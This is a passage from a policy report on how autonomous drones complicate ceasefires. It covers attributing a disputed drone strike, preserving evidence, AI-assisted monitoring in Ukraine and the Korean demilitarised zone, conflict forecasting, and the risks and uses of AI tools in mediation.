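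That fear has a basis in Ukraine. Kyiv accuses Moscow of breaking 25 ceasefire agreements since 2014, according to CSIS's *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?*. In autumn 2026, the two sides held the longest ceasefire of the full-scale war so that civilians could leave Russian-occupied Oleshky. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Arms Trends in Ukraine* that Russia used the pause to strengthen its forces in the region.

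Doubts about A's control of its machines make A's intentions harder for B to judge. Suppose B thinks there is a 70 percent chance that A is sincere about a ceasefire, and a 90 percent chance that an insincere A would attack in the first week. If a sincere A with good control has only a 5 percent chance of a stray attack that week, one attack lowers B's estimate of A's sincerity to 11 percent. If A has poor control and the chance of a stray attack is 50 percent, one attack lowers the estimate only to 56 percent.

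Poor control therefore gives B more reason to forgive, which might help the truce survive, but it also gives a dishonest A an excuse for attacks that it ordered. And if stray attacks happen in half of all weeks, B's public may stop caring whether A is sincere.

Charap and colleagues call pulling troops back an important signal of commitment, partly because the side that does it gives something up. Pulling back drones is a weaker signal because they can return to the front within hours. A would send a stronger one by putting them in a store with sensors around it, as Kemp suggests for withdrawn weapons, so that monitors would notice if anyone took them out.

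*Code, Command, and Conflict*, a December 2025 white paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers crisis diplomacy and "militarised bargaining", in which states use or threaten force to get what they want in a dispute. It argues that autonomous weapons let a state project power cheaply and so make its threats more credible without a large mobilisation. That is plausible if the opponent doubts that the state can afford to act. If the opponent doubts the state's resolve, threatening to use autonomous weapons may persuade less than sending soldiers, because it puts fewer lives at risk.

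The Belfer study also warns that too much automation can undermine the diplomatic channels that would calm a crisis, though this warning rests on argument because the study group ran no experiment on bargaining. The study also describes "opaque accountability", where nobody can clearly say who is responsible for what an AI system did. A mediator would meet this problem as soon as A and B began arguing about the lorry. The study's eleven recommendations mainly cover the design, testing and regulation of military AI. They include continuous monitoring after deployment and clearer rules on state responsibility, both of which would help an investigation.

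### Investigating a disputed attack

The evidence about the midnight drone would be spread across both sides and the monitors.

| Record | Who has it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Mission file | A | Whether A set the drone to stop at midnight |
| Radio log | A | When contact failed and whether A sent a recall |
| Wreckage and onboard memory | B | The software version and what the drone detected |
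| Jamming log | B | Whether B's jamming blocked the recall |
| Radar track | Monitors | When the drone took off and where it flew |

Neither side can settle the question alone, and each has a reason to withhold information. A may not want B to read its targeting software, while B may not want to admit that its jamming contributed to the driver's death.

Small Wars Journal notes that a drone working without a data link may leave no operator log or video, which makes ceasefire violations harder to verify and easier to deny. A ceasefire could require every armed drone to carry a recorder, but soldiers would have to fit the recorders before the truce, and an explosive drone usually destroys itself.

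The first task is to stop anyone from changing the evidence. Within an hour of the attack, A could give a neutral party a digital fingerprint of its log without revealing the log. If the fingerprint still matches later, nobody has altered the log since A handed the fingerprint over, but A might have forged the log before then. Kemp suggests similar safeguards for monitors' data, including watermarked images and a record of everyone who handles them. Kemp also proposes logging radio signals on the same clock as video and radar. If a ceasefire began at midnight, a clock that was five minutes fast could make a lawful attack at 23:57 look like a violation.

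A joint team can then compare the records. Charap and colleagues find that commissions with members from both sides appear to be the most useful way to resolve disputes. Kemp describes a "three-in-a-jeep" model, in which a monitor visits the site with a representative of each party.

The most sensitive question is whether the team should say who was responsible. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) monitored the Minsk ceasefires in eastern Ukraine but had no mandate to attribute violations. Charap and colleagues cite this as one reason those agreements failed. Kemp adds that when monitors publish violations without attributing them, each side can pick out the incidents that make the other look bad. However, a party that expects blame may refuse to let the monitors in. Investigators could reduce that risk by sending their findings to the joint commission before publishing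 them.

The team would have little time, because governments may not wait for its results. Bosack notes that after a mine exploded in a border area in November 2025, Thailand suspended its obligations under a peace accord with Cambodia the same day it alleged a Cambodian violation. In the midnight example, the agreement could require both sides to observe the ceasefire for 48 hours while the team works, except in immediate self-defence.

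### AI as a ceasefire monitor

Monitored ceasefires last longer than unmonitored ones, according to UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute. This may be partly because parties that accept monitors already want the ceasefire to last. Even so, there is a good case for making monitoring cheaper.

South Korea already uses cameras with AI recognition software in the demilitarised zone with North Korea. The zone is 240 km long and holds an estimated two million mines and unexploded shells, so using cameras is much safer than sending patrols. Bosack describes a three-phase plan that begins with robots working beside soldiers, then moves the operators to a rear base. In the final phase, the systems would work autonomously, and people would step in only when something went wrong.

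Camera images are hard to interpret. North Korean soldiers sometimes do manual work in the demilitarized zone, and on a thermal camera an axe can look like a gun. People also defect across the zone. Bosack does not say how often the software makes such mistakes. An error would matter most if the software controlled weapons. South Korea has placed remotely controlled machine guns and grenade launchers in the zone. In a 2020 exchange of fire, one of these weapons failed to shoot. A gun that instead kept firing after the operator released the trigger could restart the war. Bosack would let fixed surveillance equipment operate autonomously but keep armed or mobile systems under direct human control.

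For Ukraine there are only proposals. Charap and colleagues recommend a centre that would combine data from all the sensors and use AI so that it needs fewer analysts. Kemp proposes that each authorised drone broadcast a constantly changing digital signature, recorded on a ledger that both parties could read. Any drone without a valid signature would set off an alarm. This system could distinguish the monitors' drones from intruders within seconds, but a stolen key would let an attacker's drone pass as a monitor's.

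The parties may also attack the monitors' equipment. OSCE monitors in Ukraine lost cameras and drones to gunfire and jamming. Kemp explains that the parties expect less serious consequences for shooting a camera than for turning a person away, and may do it to test how the monitors react. Charap and colleagues want agreements to treat such interference as a violation in itself.

### AI for early warning and mediation

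Early warning has the longest record of use. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run ViEWS, a system that forecasts monthly conflict deaths up to three years ahead. Such forecasts work best where fighting is already under way, since past violence is the strongest predictor of future violence. New wars in peaceful places are much harder to predict, although they are the ones a mediator would most want to know about.

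The UN has used AI to hear from more people than could fit in a negotiating room. In 2020 its envoys consulted hundreds of Yemenis and Libyans online, using software that grouped their written answers and showed which ones had wide support. Researchers later tried using machine learning to sort records of the Yemen talks by topic and show where the parties disagreed. This can save a mediator reading time, but it is not evidence that the talks produced a better agreement.

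The best-known controlled test of an AI mediator involved ordinary citizens. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Google DeepMind asked more than 5,000 people in Britain to discuss political questions in small groups. A language model read their opinions and drafted a statement that the whole group might accept. Participants preferred the model's statements 56 percent of the time over those of human mediators, who were other participants rather than professionals. Unlike warring parties, the people in these groups had no reason to fear that the others would attack them.

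AI seems most useful in mediation where both sides can check its work. GCSP's *Third-party Support for Ceasefire Mediation in Ukraine* lists tasks that outsiders could take on, such as drafting text and standardising report formats. A language model could help with both, and each party's lawyers would read every word before anyone signed. Using a model to predict what a party will concede is riskier, because the party cannot see or correct the prediction. Current models may also predict concessions poorly, since none of the models in Payne's nuclear games ever chose one.

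A tool can be biased without anyone intending it. If one side has a free press and the other censors its news, a model trained on public reports will have far more information about the first side's losses and internal disputes. It may overestimate how close that side is to giving in. The mediator could ask each party to correct the tool's summary of its own position, but not of its opponent's.

A break-in to the mediator's AI system could do more damage. Suppose A has told the mediator in confidence that it would accept a 10 km buffer zone, although it publicly demands 30 km. If B steals the record of this, B has no reason to offer more than 10 km. The mediator could keep such secrets out of the system, but the system's analysis would then be less useful.

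Even an accurate and secure tool will fail if one party thinks it serves the other's interests. Moscow would be reluctant to accept an American model, and Kyiv might be just as reluctant to accept a Chinese one. Kemp found that OSCE monitors faced similar suspicion because monitoring was hard to distinguish from spying, and concluded that the parties must consent to any technology. The Black Sea grain deal is a possible example of how to run a shared system. Russia, Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN all had staff in its coordination centre in Istanbul, so each could watch what the others did with the information.
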